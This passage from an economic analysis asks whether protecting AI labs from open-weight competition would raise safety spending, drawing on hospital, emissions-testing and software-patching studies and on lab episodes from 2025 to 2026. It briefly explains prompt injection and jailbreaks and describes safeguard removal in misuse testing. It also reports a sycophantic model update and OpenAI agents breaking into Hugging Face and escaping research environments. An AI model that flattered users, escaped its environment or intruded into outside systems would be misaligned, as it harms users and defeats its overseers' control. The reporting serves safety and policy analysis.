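Complacency can reduce both safety spending and danger, because a complacent lab would also do less to make its models more powerful. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on capabilities and $1 billion on safety, and complacency cuts both by a tenth. Capabilities spending falls by $1 billion and safety spending by $100 million. If a dollar of safety work offsets the danger from nine dollars of capabilities work, as in the earlier example, the lost safety work adds as much danger as $900 million of capabilities work would. That is less than the danger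 avoided by cutting $1 billion of capabilities work, so danger falls slightly overall.

The result reverses if slack affects safety more than capabilities. With the other closed labs still close behind, the lab might cut capabilities work by only 2%, or $200 million, but safety work by the full 10%. Danger would then grow as much as if the lab had added $700 million of capabilities work.

Losing open-weight competitors seems unlikely to cause such a cut in third-party safety. The companies Flammer studied did no more for society at large when competition increased, so there is little reason to think they would do less when it fell. The staff who want safety work, the fear of a disaster and the prospect of government action would all remain. Customer-facing safety is at greater risk, but a lab that neglected it would lose business to another closed lab. Complacency is a good reason to expect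 protected labs to offer worse and more expensive small models, but a much weaker reason to expect a catastrophe.

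## When competition for customers rewards safety

How much safety work a protected lab would neglect depends on how much its customers would otherwise have demanded. Competition for customers gives a firm a reason to make its product safer if buyers can tell how safe it is, want it to be safe, and suffer the harm themselves when it isn't. Good brakes meet all three conditions, but a quiet exhaust doesn't meet the last, because the neighbours hear most of the noise.

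### Which buyers a seller listens to

In 1975 the economist Michael Spence analysed a monopolist that chooses both the price and the quality of its product. The firm can supply too much or too little quality even if every buyer judges quality correctly. This is because it can raise its price after an improvement only by what the improvement is worth to the buyer closest to giving up the product, regardless of what it is worth to everyone else.

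Suppose a lab with no rivals sells a model to equal numbers of hospitals and hobbyists. The model is worth $25 a month to a hospital and $20 to a hobbyist, so the lab earns most by charging everyone $20. An automatic check on every answer would cost the lab $5 per customer and make the model worth $12 more to a hospital and $2 more to a hobbyist. For one hospital and one hobbyist together, the check is worth $14 and costs $10. But the lab can raise its price only to $22 without losing the hobbyists, so it would collect $4 more from the two and spend $10. Selling only to hospitals would earn it even less, so the lab leaves the check out.

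The lab supplies too much safety if the buyers closest to leaving care about it most. Suppose experienced users value the model at $35 and a safety check at $2, while nervous newcomers value the model at $20 and the check at $12. If the check costs the lab $8 per customer, providing it to one customer of each type costs $16 but is worth only $14 to them. The lab adds it anyway, because it can then charge everyone $32 instead of $20 without losing the newcomers.

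Labs can avoid part of this problem by selling several versions at different prices. But a lab with rivals also has to please the customers most likely to leave, and an open-weight model changes who they are. The lab has a reason to refuse less if the model mainly attracts people who dislike refusals, and to protect data better if it mainly attracts hospitals that want to keep patients' records on their own computers. Protection from open-weight competition would make the lab less attentive to both groups. People outside the sale have no influence on the price in either case.

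### English hospitals under two sets of rules

England has tried hospital competition twice, with different results. From 1991, public hospitals had to win contracts from local health authorities, which bought care in bulk and negotiated the price. The authorities could see how long patients waited, but they knew very little about how well hospitals treated them.

Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and quality*, compared areas with more and less hospital competition from 1991 to 1999, using deaths after heart attacks to measure quality. Where hospitals faced more competition, waiting times fell but the death rate worsened relative to other areas. Hospital Healthcare, a trade publication, reported that this harm more than cancelled a 7% gain from better technology. Propper and her co-authors concluded that hospitals had cut unmeasured quality to improve waiting times, which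 were visible to everyone.

The second attempt began in 2006, when family doctors had to start offering patients a choice of at least four hospitals for planned treatment. The government set a fixed price for each procedure, so a hospital could no longer win patients by charging less. The government also gave patients more information about waiting times and, later, about death rates.

In *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011) compared death rates across areas with different levels of hospital competition, since this reform mattered more where patients had several hospitals within reach. They studied heart attacks because emergency patients don't compare hospitals, so a good hospital can't attract the healthier cases. After the reform, the share of these patients who died within 30 days fell about 0.31 percentage points a year faster where competition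 was one standard deviation higher. The average death rate from 2002 to 2008 was 13.82%.

*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared about 160 hospitals in 2003 and 2007, before and after the reform. A hospital whose market was 10% less concentrated had a heart-attack death rate 2.46% lower, or about a third of a percentage point. Deaths from other causes also fell, by a smaller proportion, and spending did not rise. Hospitals with low death rates before the reform gained more patients afterwards than those with high ones, which suggests that patients or their doctors were responding to quality.

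Hospitals were competing for planned operations, so it isn't obvious why emergency care should improve. The most likely explanation is better management of the whole hospital, which Bloom and his co-authors also found in the study described in the previous section. But Mordoh (2011), in *Critical Review of the Quality and Competition Measures and Indentification Strategies*, points out that researchers hadn't shown how the benefit spreads from planned to emergency care, or why heart-attack deaths should be a good measure of overall quality.

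The heart-attack result also weakened with more data. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, followed patients until 2010 and adjusted for the type of heart attack, stroke or hip fracture. They found that the reform had no statistically significant effect on deaths from heart attacks or strokes. It lowered the death rate after hip fractures by 0.62 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.5%, but this estimate only just reached significance.

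Fixed prices help only if the seller makes money on each extra customer. According to *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe*, a 2024 review, after the reform hip and knee replacements got worse at English hospitals that faced more competition, apparently because hospitals lost more money on those operations. The quality of heart bypass operations, on which hospitals lost less, did not change.

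The two periods differed in how prices were set, what buyers knew and who did the choosing, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. The AI market more closely resembles the market of the 1990s. Labs compete on price, and customers can easily compare price and speed but struggle to judge the tests a lab ran before release. Cheap open-weight models add to the pressure on price, which is a reason to worry about the quality that customers can't see. Protecting labs from these models would relieve some of that pressure and make each customer more profitable to win, but it wouldn't make that quality any easier for customers to judge.

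### Emissions tests and security patches

Fixed prices can also make competition harmful when buyers want something that is bad for other people. In New York State, private garages run the emissions tests that cars must pass, and the state limits what they can charge. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

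Drivers could see which garages were lenient, and most valued leniency, but everyone nearby breathed the exhaust. The hospitals after 2006 also had fixed prices and rivals close by, but their patients' own survival depended on the quality of care. Who bears the harm can therefore explain why the two results differ, while the price rule can't because it applied in both cases.

Competition worked better for security flaws in software. Arora, Forman, Nandkumar and Telang (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, compared flaws that affected different numbers of companies. A company repaired its product faster when more of its direct rivals had the same flaw. It was also faster when companies in other markets shared the flaw. Those companies can't take its customers, so rivalry isn't the whole explanation. A company also has reason to hurry because once another company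 publishes a repair, attackers can study it to learn how to exploit products that still have the flaw.

Some security problems in AI models harm the customer, while others give the user something they want. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and a customer's AI agent follows them. The customer may lose money or data, so a lab that is slow to fix the problem may lose the customer, as a slow software company would. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives help it is meant to refuse. That user is glad the safeguard failed, like a driver whose polluting car passes an emissions test.

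### Tsoy's model of who pays for AI safety

Many people use a lab's model through another company, such as a bank with a support chatbot. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how much safety work the lab and those companies would do if they cared only about profit. The model has one lab and several competing firms that use its AI. Events happen in this order:

1. The lab chooses how much safety training to do.
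2. Each firm bargains with the lab over a fee.
3. Each firm may add safety training of its own, using data suited to its business.
4. The firms compete for consumers.

Accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, cost the firm money through fines or a damaged reputation. The lab doesn't pay for them directly. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is:

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents with only basic training. The amount of training data the lab has is n, and the amount the firm has is k. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, which makes the lab's general data less useful to the firm than its own, and β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as the data grows.

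If each unit of data costs the firm λ, and A is the profit the firm loses when its unit cost rises by one, the firm adds data until the next unit costs as much as it saves. Its total safety level is then:

k + n^ρ = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

If the lab has already supplied more than this, the firm adds nothing.

Competition among the firms makes A larger. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Each agency values the customers it wins this way, even though the agencies as a group gain nothing when customers switch. If five agencies offer fairly similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0, unrelated, to 1, identical) and β is 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency responds to its costs 2.33 times as strongly as it would if they all maximised their joint profit, and that its safety level is 53% higher.

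Competing agencies are safer than the same agencies would be in a cartel, but adding an agency makes each of them slightly less safe, at least while they do some of the safety work themselves. With the same numbers, each agency chooses a safety level 17% lower when there are five than when there are two, because each sells less and has less to gain from cutting its costs.

A safer model saves the firms money, and the lab benefits only by bargaining for a share of that saving through its fees. Suppose a dollar of the lab's safety work saves each of the five agencies 30 cents, or $1.50 in total. If the lab has half the bargaining power and charges a subscription, it collects 75 cents, which is less than the dollar it would spend, so it doesn't do the work. If it charges by the token, it collects even less, about 64 cents. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the lab to do more, but each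 bargains separately.

Underinvestment by the lab may not lower total safety if the travel agencies do the missing work themselves at greater expense. They can guard against bad advice on cancelled bookings, but few could test whether a frontier model would help someone build a weapon, and none would profit from doing so. Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophic risk, so it applies to customer-facing safety.

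### What a cheap open alternative changes in the model

In an appendix, Tsoy considers the case of several labs, and then the case of an open-weight model that the firms could use instead. Both give the firms a better alternative if they can't agree on a fee, so the lab has to charge less, but it does the same amount of safety work.

Suppose a lab's model is worth $100,000 a year to an agency, compared with using no AI, and the lab's safety work accounts for $10,000 of that. If the two split the gain equally, the lab earns $50,000 before its own costs. If a free open model becomes available that is just as good apart from the safety work, the lab's model is worth only $10,000 more to the agency than the free one, and the lab earns $5,000. But in either case, if the lab does more safety work worth another $1,000 a year to the agency, it earns $500 more.

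On this account, protecting the lab from open-weight competition would raise its fee tenfold without changing its incentive to invest in safety. When the open model is available, the lab can charge only for being safer. This is the most favourable case for the idea that open competition pushes labs to sell themselves as the safe choice, yet even here the lab does no more safety work than before, though it would probably advertise that work more.

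A shield could still matter in two ways. First, an agency that switches to the open model loses the lab's safety work and has only its own, so accidents may become more common among the firms that switch. A ban on business use of the open model would bring some of them back to the lab. Second, the economic model leaves out the cost of training the AI. A lab that earned $5,000 per customer instead of $50,000 might be unable to pay for its next model, and would then be short of money for safety too.

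The result depends on customers finding it hard to switch labs. If switching were easy, Tsoy notes, several labs would cut their prices until none made a profit. The earlier evidence suggests that switching is hard for Anthropic's coding customers, but it is easier for a company that uses a model to sort emails.

### What business buyers ask for

Business buyers do bear some of the cost when AI fails. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. In McKinsey's 2025 survey *The State of AI*, nearly a third of respondents said inaccurate AI output had caused problems at their organisations.

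Labs have responded to such worries with contracts as well as better models. In November 2023 OpenAI promised to defend its business customers against copyright claims over its models' output and to pay the costs. Developers that put weights online for anyone to download usually offer nothing like this, so a lab can use a legal guarantee to sell itself as the safer choice, though the guarantee doesn't necessarily make the model safer. In Tsoy's analysis, when part of the existing accident costs moves from the firms to the lab, the lab raises its price to compensate and safety stays the same.

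Some buyers think open models are the safe choice. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 70 business leaders in early 2024 and interviewed dozens more. They adopted open models mainly for control, including the security of their own data, and for the ability to adapt the model, both of which mattered far more to them than cost. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers, for example, doesn't have to trust a lab with its records. For these buyers, open-weight competition gives labs a reason to improve data protection, and protecting labs from that competition would weaken it.

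All of these buyers were trying to protect themselves. The table applies the conditions from the start of this section to four kinds of protection.

| Protection | Can the buyer judge it? | Does the buyer want it? | Who mainly suffers if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Often, after some use | Yes | The buyer and its customers |
| Defence against prompt injection | Partly, or after an incident | Yes | The buyer |
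| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | The buyer mostly notices mistaken refusals | Rarely enough to pay for it | The victims of the attack |
| Tests for loss of control | Hardly at all | Little commercial reason | Everyone |

Competition for customers should reward the first two and do little for the others. This matches what Flammer found after tariff cuts.

Even a bank, which buys AI and is also a likely target of AI-assisted attacks, has little incentive to pay a more careful lab extra to reduce that risk if it is one of 10,000 customers. Moving its business would hardly change how likely an attack is, and the bank would pay the whole extra price while sharing the benefit with every other possible victim. Government departments and very large companies have more influence, since a lab may change its practices to win a single contract.

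### Refusals that drive customers away

Customers can also push a lab towards less safety. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that earlier Claude models had often refused harmless requests and promised that the new ones would do so less. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many others, and that the company would relax them. Both companies thought that refusals were putting users off, though neither case shows that open-weight models caused the changes.

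Users also sometimes misjudge what is good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Users had liked it in trials, though some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI withdrew it within days. A lab that followed only its customers' ratings would have kept it, so competition can fail to reward even safety that protects customers when they enjoy a product that harms them slowly.

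Mistaken refusals cost a lab more when an open model is available, because users can switch to it. The lab's response depends on how cheaply it can reduce those mistakes. Suppose a filter catches a few dangerous requests in every million but also blocks 5,000 harmless ones. Suppose also that each user who leaves costs the lab $200, and that the lab values the filter at $20,000 per million requests in avoided scandal and legal trouble.

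| | 1% of wrongly refused users leave | 3% leave |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the present filter | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost of a filter with 1,000 mistakes, if the improvement costs $10,000 | $12,000 | $16,000 |
| Cost of the same filter, if the improvement costs $15,000 | $17,000 | $21,000 |

If only 1% of customers leave, the lab keeps its current filter. If 3% leave, that filter costs more than it is worth. The lab will improve it if the improvement costs $10,000, which benefits both customers and outsiders because the lab still blocks dangerous requests. If the improvement costs $15,000, the lab removes the filter, and outsiders lose their protection.

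Competition can lead a lab to fund research into more accurate safeguards, or to drop the safeguards it has. The risk that a lab will drop them is greatest for threats where harmful requests are hard to tell from harmless ones. Much of cybersecurity is like this, because someone repairing a program and someone attacking it ask many of the same questions.

Protection from open-weight competition would ease this pressure only to the extent that users were leaving for open models, since annoyed users can also switch to another closed lab. If protection cut the share who leave from 3% to 2.5%, the current filter would still cost the lab $25,000, and the lab would still have to improve it or drop it. A ban on business use of open models might have a smaller effect, because it wouldn't apply to individuals.

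## What labs spend on safety, and what they did after open-weight releases

Customers notice when a model refuses a request, but they can't see most other safety spending, and labs publish little about it. That makes it hard to check whether open-weight competition has raised or lowered this spending. A few recent disclosures give a rough idea of the amounts, and three open-weight releases, in January 2025, August 2025 and July 2026, give some idea of how labs react.

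### The latest figures

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing power between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The figure leaves out the chips that serve customers, so safety research used a smaller share of the company's total computing power.

If half of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter went to research and development, safety's 6% share of that half would have cost about $300 million, a little under 2% of the quarter's revenue.

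If protection from open-weight competition brought Anthropic an extra $1.7 billion a quarter, the generous estimate used earlier, and the company spent it all on computing in the same proportions, about $50 million would go to safety, or three cents of each dollar. In the earlier example, three cents was just enough to replace the safety computing that the lab moved to its new customers. Keeping danger from growing would take ten cents if a dollar of safety work offset nine dollars of capabilities work.

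This probably understates Anthropic's effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays the company's warning that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. A hundred people designing tests and reading transcripts cost a lot in salaries but use few chips. One week is also a very small sample. If a big training run started the next week, safety's share would fall even if no safety project were cancelled.

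Anthropic publishes the share anyway because it considers computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Hiding a data centre is harder than changing a researcher's job title, so outsiders could check a lab's total computing power fairly well. They would have much more trouble checking how the lab divides it.

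Staff numbers are easy to understand, but they may soon be a poor measure of a lab's safety work. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that the company's staff working on the safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. That was a useful warning at the time. But *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company now tells investors its models perform a growing share of its research, including safety research. A lab could therefore halve its safety team and still run more experiments. It could also come to rely on models whose faults those experiments were supposed to find, a risk Anthropic lists in its filing.

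Some safety spending goes to monitoring rather than research. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000 of them. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so most urgent go to a human reviewer. Monitoring protects Anthropic's own computers as well as everyone else's, so even a selfish lab would do some of it.

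Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises outside evaluators, who would help, though competition limits what they can publish. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers. Anthropic would still want to hide such evidence from OpenAI even if it were protected from open-weight competition.

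Anthropic's share prospectus is of limited use. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Rijo found one significant addition in the November version, a warning that the company might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of dramatic AI-driven acceleration. Investors can learn from this that extra precautions may be due, but not how much they would cost.

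### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen sources, that the team never received close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

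Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the computing power it set aside would soon have been a small share of its total. Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing has roughly tripled each year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 0.7% of the amount three years later. Newspapers often shortened the promise to "20% of its compute", which sounds like a lasting share.

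Open-weight competition probably didn't cause the shortfall. The team dissolved eight months before DeepSeek R1 was released, and Leike's complaint was about OpenAI's own priorities. The episode suggests that protected labs might not put extra resources into safety, because the team was short of computing power even though it was famous, OpenAI had made a public promise, and the company's total computing power was growing fast.

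### Why safety research is hard to classify

Much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it sell better. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it to give AI goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it on GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The method then helped make ChatGPT a success.

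An accountant could reasonably classify that work as either safety or product development, so a lab could report more safety spending without doing anything differently. The problem is smaller for work that customers wouldn't pay for, such as testing whether a model hides its intentions, but even that may teach researchers how to build a more capable model.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a rule for governments that want to limit capabilities research. The rule errs toward counting safety work as capabilities, because a lab under a limit would have a strong incentive to relabel capabilities work as safety. It also leaves out activities that use little computing power. That makes sense for slowing capabilities research, but a measure of safety spending that did the same would miss a lot of the cheapest and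 perhaps most valuable safety work.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how outsiders could check the classification. Each lab would log every job on its chips with details such as the hours used, the user, the model and the data, and auditors would look for false entries. Dean and Larsen estimate that this could keep the error to about 6% even if labs tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a lab's computing power, the error is easily small enough to check a slowdown like their hypothetical one, in which capabilities research falls from 66% of computing power to 20%. But for safety research at Anthropic, the possible error would be as large as the reported share, so the method could not usefully check it.

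Misclassified work could also undermine a rule that required labs to spend a fixed share on safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that little is lost by committing to a share before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capabilities. In his main example, moving chips from serving customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. A lab would find this harder to accept if protection from open-weight competition made those customers more profitable.

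### Outside ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on their policies, tests and openness. It published two sets of grades in 2025.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Zhipu | F | D |
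| DeepSeek | F | D |

No company's grade fell in a half-year when open-weight competition was growing, which is mildly reassuring, but the index is a weak test. It depends heavily on what companies disclose, so a developer can improve its grade by publishing a policy it already follows. The institute also changed some of the indicators between the two editions. The grades are most useful for comparing companies at one time. The two Chinese developers, both known for open weights, scored much lower than the three leading closed labs.

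### How to tell what a lab was reacting to

Frontier labs launch something every few weeks, so a closed lab's release will come soon after almost any open-weight release. If the open-weight release caused the closed one, other things should have happened too, and checking for them helps test whether it did.

| If the cause was | The change should appear |
|---|---|
| An open-weight release | Soon afterwards, mainly in models that compete with it, at every lab losing customers to it |
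| A closed rival's launch | Around the date of that launch, mainly in the labs' best models |
| Government action | In whatever the government demanded or threatened |
| A safety incident | First at the lab responsible, in the kind of work that went wrong |

### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download for free. It matched OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on several mathematics and coding tests. A week later, Sam Altman called R1 impressive and wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. This is unusually direct evidence that an open-weight model changed a frontier lab's timetable.

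Identifying which releases moved is harder. OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January, but Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that it was a couple of weeks away. A better candidate is deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, which OpenAI launched on 2 February and documented three weeks later. The table shows when labs published safety reports for their main releases that spring.

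| Model | Release in 2025 | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 31 January | Same day |
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February | About three weeks later |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | Same day |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 27 February | Same day |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | About three weeks later |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None |
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April | Same day |

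If R1 was the reason for the late or missing reports, they should be concentrated among reasoning models. Two of the three exceptions, deep research and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fit that pattern. But OpenAI published its reports for o3-mini and o3, the models that competed most directly with R1, on time, and it skipped the report for GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model.

A report can also come out on time when the tests it describes were rushed. In April Cristina Criddle of the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, and that some of o3's testers had less than a week. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them told Criddle that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may well be true of routine checks, but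 automated tests can only look for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

Criddle attributed the rush to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. Only Meta was publishing the weights of its leading models, and its models weren't the ones OpenAI was struggling to beat. OpenAI was also already rushing before R1 came out. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed the final safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week that May, to meet a launch date one day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI acknowledged the strain on its staff but denied cutting corners.

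On the day DeepSeek published R1, President Trump revoked an order by his predecessor that had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. So labs might have tested less that spring even without R1.

Both leading labs added safeguards soon after R1's release. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and special filters against helping with biological weapons. In July, OpenAI applied its own stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent. Both companies had promised such measures for models above a certain level of capability, and they kept those promises while R1 and its successors were on the market. If open-weight competition had been pushing labs to drop safeguards, they should have kept dropping them, at least until they had a clear lead over R1. R1 probably brought a few launches forward by days or weeks, but competition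 from closed rivals better explains the shorter tests.

### OpenAI's own open-weight release, August 2025

R1 also helped persuade OpenAI to publish weights itself. Eleven days after DeepSeek's release, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In March the company announced that it would publish an open-weight model within months.

OpenAI then postponed gpt-oss twice. Altman attributed the first delay, in June, to an unexpected research result. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he announced that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests because nobody can take weights back after publishing them. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, so the second delay lasted about three weeks.

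OpenAI's researchers described their extra tests in a paper on the worst a skilled attacker could do with the weights. Ordinary tests measure a model with its safeguards in place, so they are of little use if users can remove those safeguards. The researchers therefore trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, then trained it further on biology problems with a web browser and on hacking exercises with coding tools. Even after this, it performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other developers' open models. Three groups of outside experts reviewed the testing method. OpenAI had also filtered some dangerous chemistry, biology and nuclear material out of the training data.

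This was real third-party safety work, and it came with a delay that paying customers had no reason to want. OpenAI's way of judging the results is less reassuring. If the test is whether a model adds much to the dangers posed by those already available, each stronger open-weight model from a competitor lets the next developer publish something stronger too. Chip controls that slowed Chinese developers would keep that standard stricter for longer, but a ban on business use wouldn't.

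The delay may have had other causes. Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, the day Altman announced the delay, and OpenAI may not have wanted to launch a weaker one the next week. OpenAI was also preparing GPT-5, which came out two days after gpt-oss. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, and notes that Meta was holding back its largest open model. Government pressure can't explain the extra caution, since the White House's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to publish weights.

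OpenAI responded to rivals' open models once, with gpt-oss, which didn't threaten its main business, and went on competing mostly through closed models. Lambert's timeline includes no second open model from OpenAI by August 2026. If rivals had been forcing OpenAI to compete on their terms, it should have released a series of open models, each closer to OpenAI's best model and probably with less time for tests.

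### Kimi K3 and the August 2026 pause

Kimi K3 should be the best test of the three, because it matched the top American models in several areas. The labs noticed, and OpenAI cut the price of its smallest model by 80% the same month. In October, Anthropic made it harder to extract its models' reasoning for distillation. Anthropic's change is a safeguard, and followers like Moonshot were an obvious target. But it mainly protects Anthropic's investment, and it benefits outsiders only if it delays a dangerous open model.

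It's hard to detect any effect of K3 on release dates. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, too soon after K3 for the company to have done more than move the date. The cheaper models that OpenAI and Anthropic launched in September look more like responses to each other than to K3. To find out whether K3 shortened testing, researchers would need to know how long each lab tested these models and their predecessors.

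On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) adds that the company was overhauling its research and training systems.

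OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause: its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and tests suggested that the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra might have "critical" hacking ability, the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards during the development of such a model as well as before its release, so OpenAI had already promised something close to a pause. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) also connects the announcement with Bernie Sanders's threat of Senate action.

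The details of the pause fit a safety incident very well. The lab responsible for the incident was the one that paused. It stopped the kind of training that produces capable agents, then worked on the research environments from which agents had escaped. If competition from K3 had determined OpenAI's pace, a few weeks after K3's release would have been a strange time to pause. OpenAI might have paused for longer without K3, but Raschka's measure makes that doubtful, because K3 was 95 days behind at release and a two-week pause used up less than a sixth of that gap.

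Closed rivals were much closer. GPT-6 Astra was on sale within about five weeks of the announcement. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, blamed its race with OpenAI. Treasury Secretary Bessent instead argued that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. He worried that China would pull ahead, which is a reason to race whether or not Chinese developers publish their weights.

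In February, five months before K3, Anthropic had also made its promise to delay dangerous models conditional on having a significant lead. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* describes the change as part of growing competition among labs and between countries. The article also gives slight evidence of the opposite effect. Claude reached the top of Apple's download chart after Anthropic refused to let the military use it for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, so at least some customers seem to reward a company for restraint that doesn't benefit them directly.

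In the three episodes, open-weight models clearly affected prices and plausibly affected a few launch dates. Their effect on third-party safety is much harder to find. The biggest changes in testing and safeguards coincided with closed rivals' launches, new capabilities or an accident. Three episodes can't rule out a slow effect, such as a safety team that grows by 10% a year instead of 15%. But anyone who expects protection from open-weight competition to make testing much more careful needs to explain why stronger open models haven't visibly made it less careful.

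### What open-weight developers did themselves

Protecting frontier labs would move some customers to them from open-weight developers, so the safety work of open-weight developers matters too. DeepSeek's early safety record was bad. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested an updated R1 with a common jailbreaking technique. The model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. Customers who moved from that model to a closed lab would have brought more AI use under working safeguards, but attackers would have had no reason to move.

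Moonshot has since gone beyond teaching a model to refuse by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, an article in The Next Web, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the 57.5-point improvement it would otherwise have made.

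The loss of 9.5 points is both the benefit of the removal and one of its drawbacks, because defenders need the same skills as attackers. Even after the removal, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on Raschka's measure in December. The removal didn't make the model safe, because K3.1 Pro is still a far better tool for an attacker than K3.

Anyone can cheaply train a downloaded model to stop refusing dangerous requests, but teaching it information that was removed from its training data takes more work. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) filtered information related to biological weapons out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked that knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtering didn't noticeably reduce their general abilities. They could still use dangerous information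 supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Hacking knowledge is probably harder to remove than biology, because a model that understands programs well enough to repair them can work out a good deal about breaking them. An 81% score after the removal suggests this.

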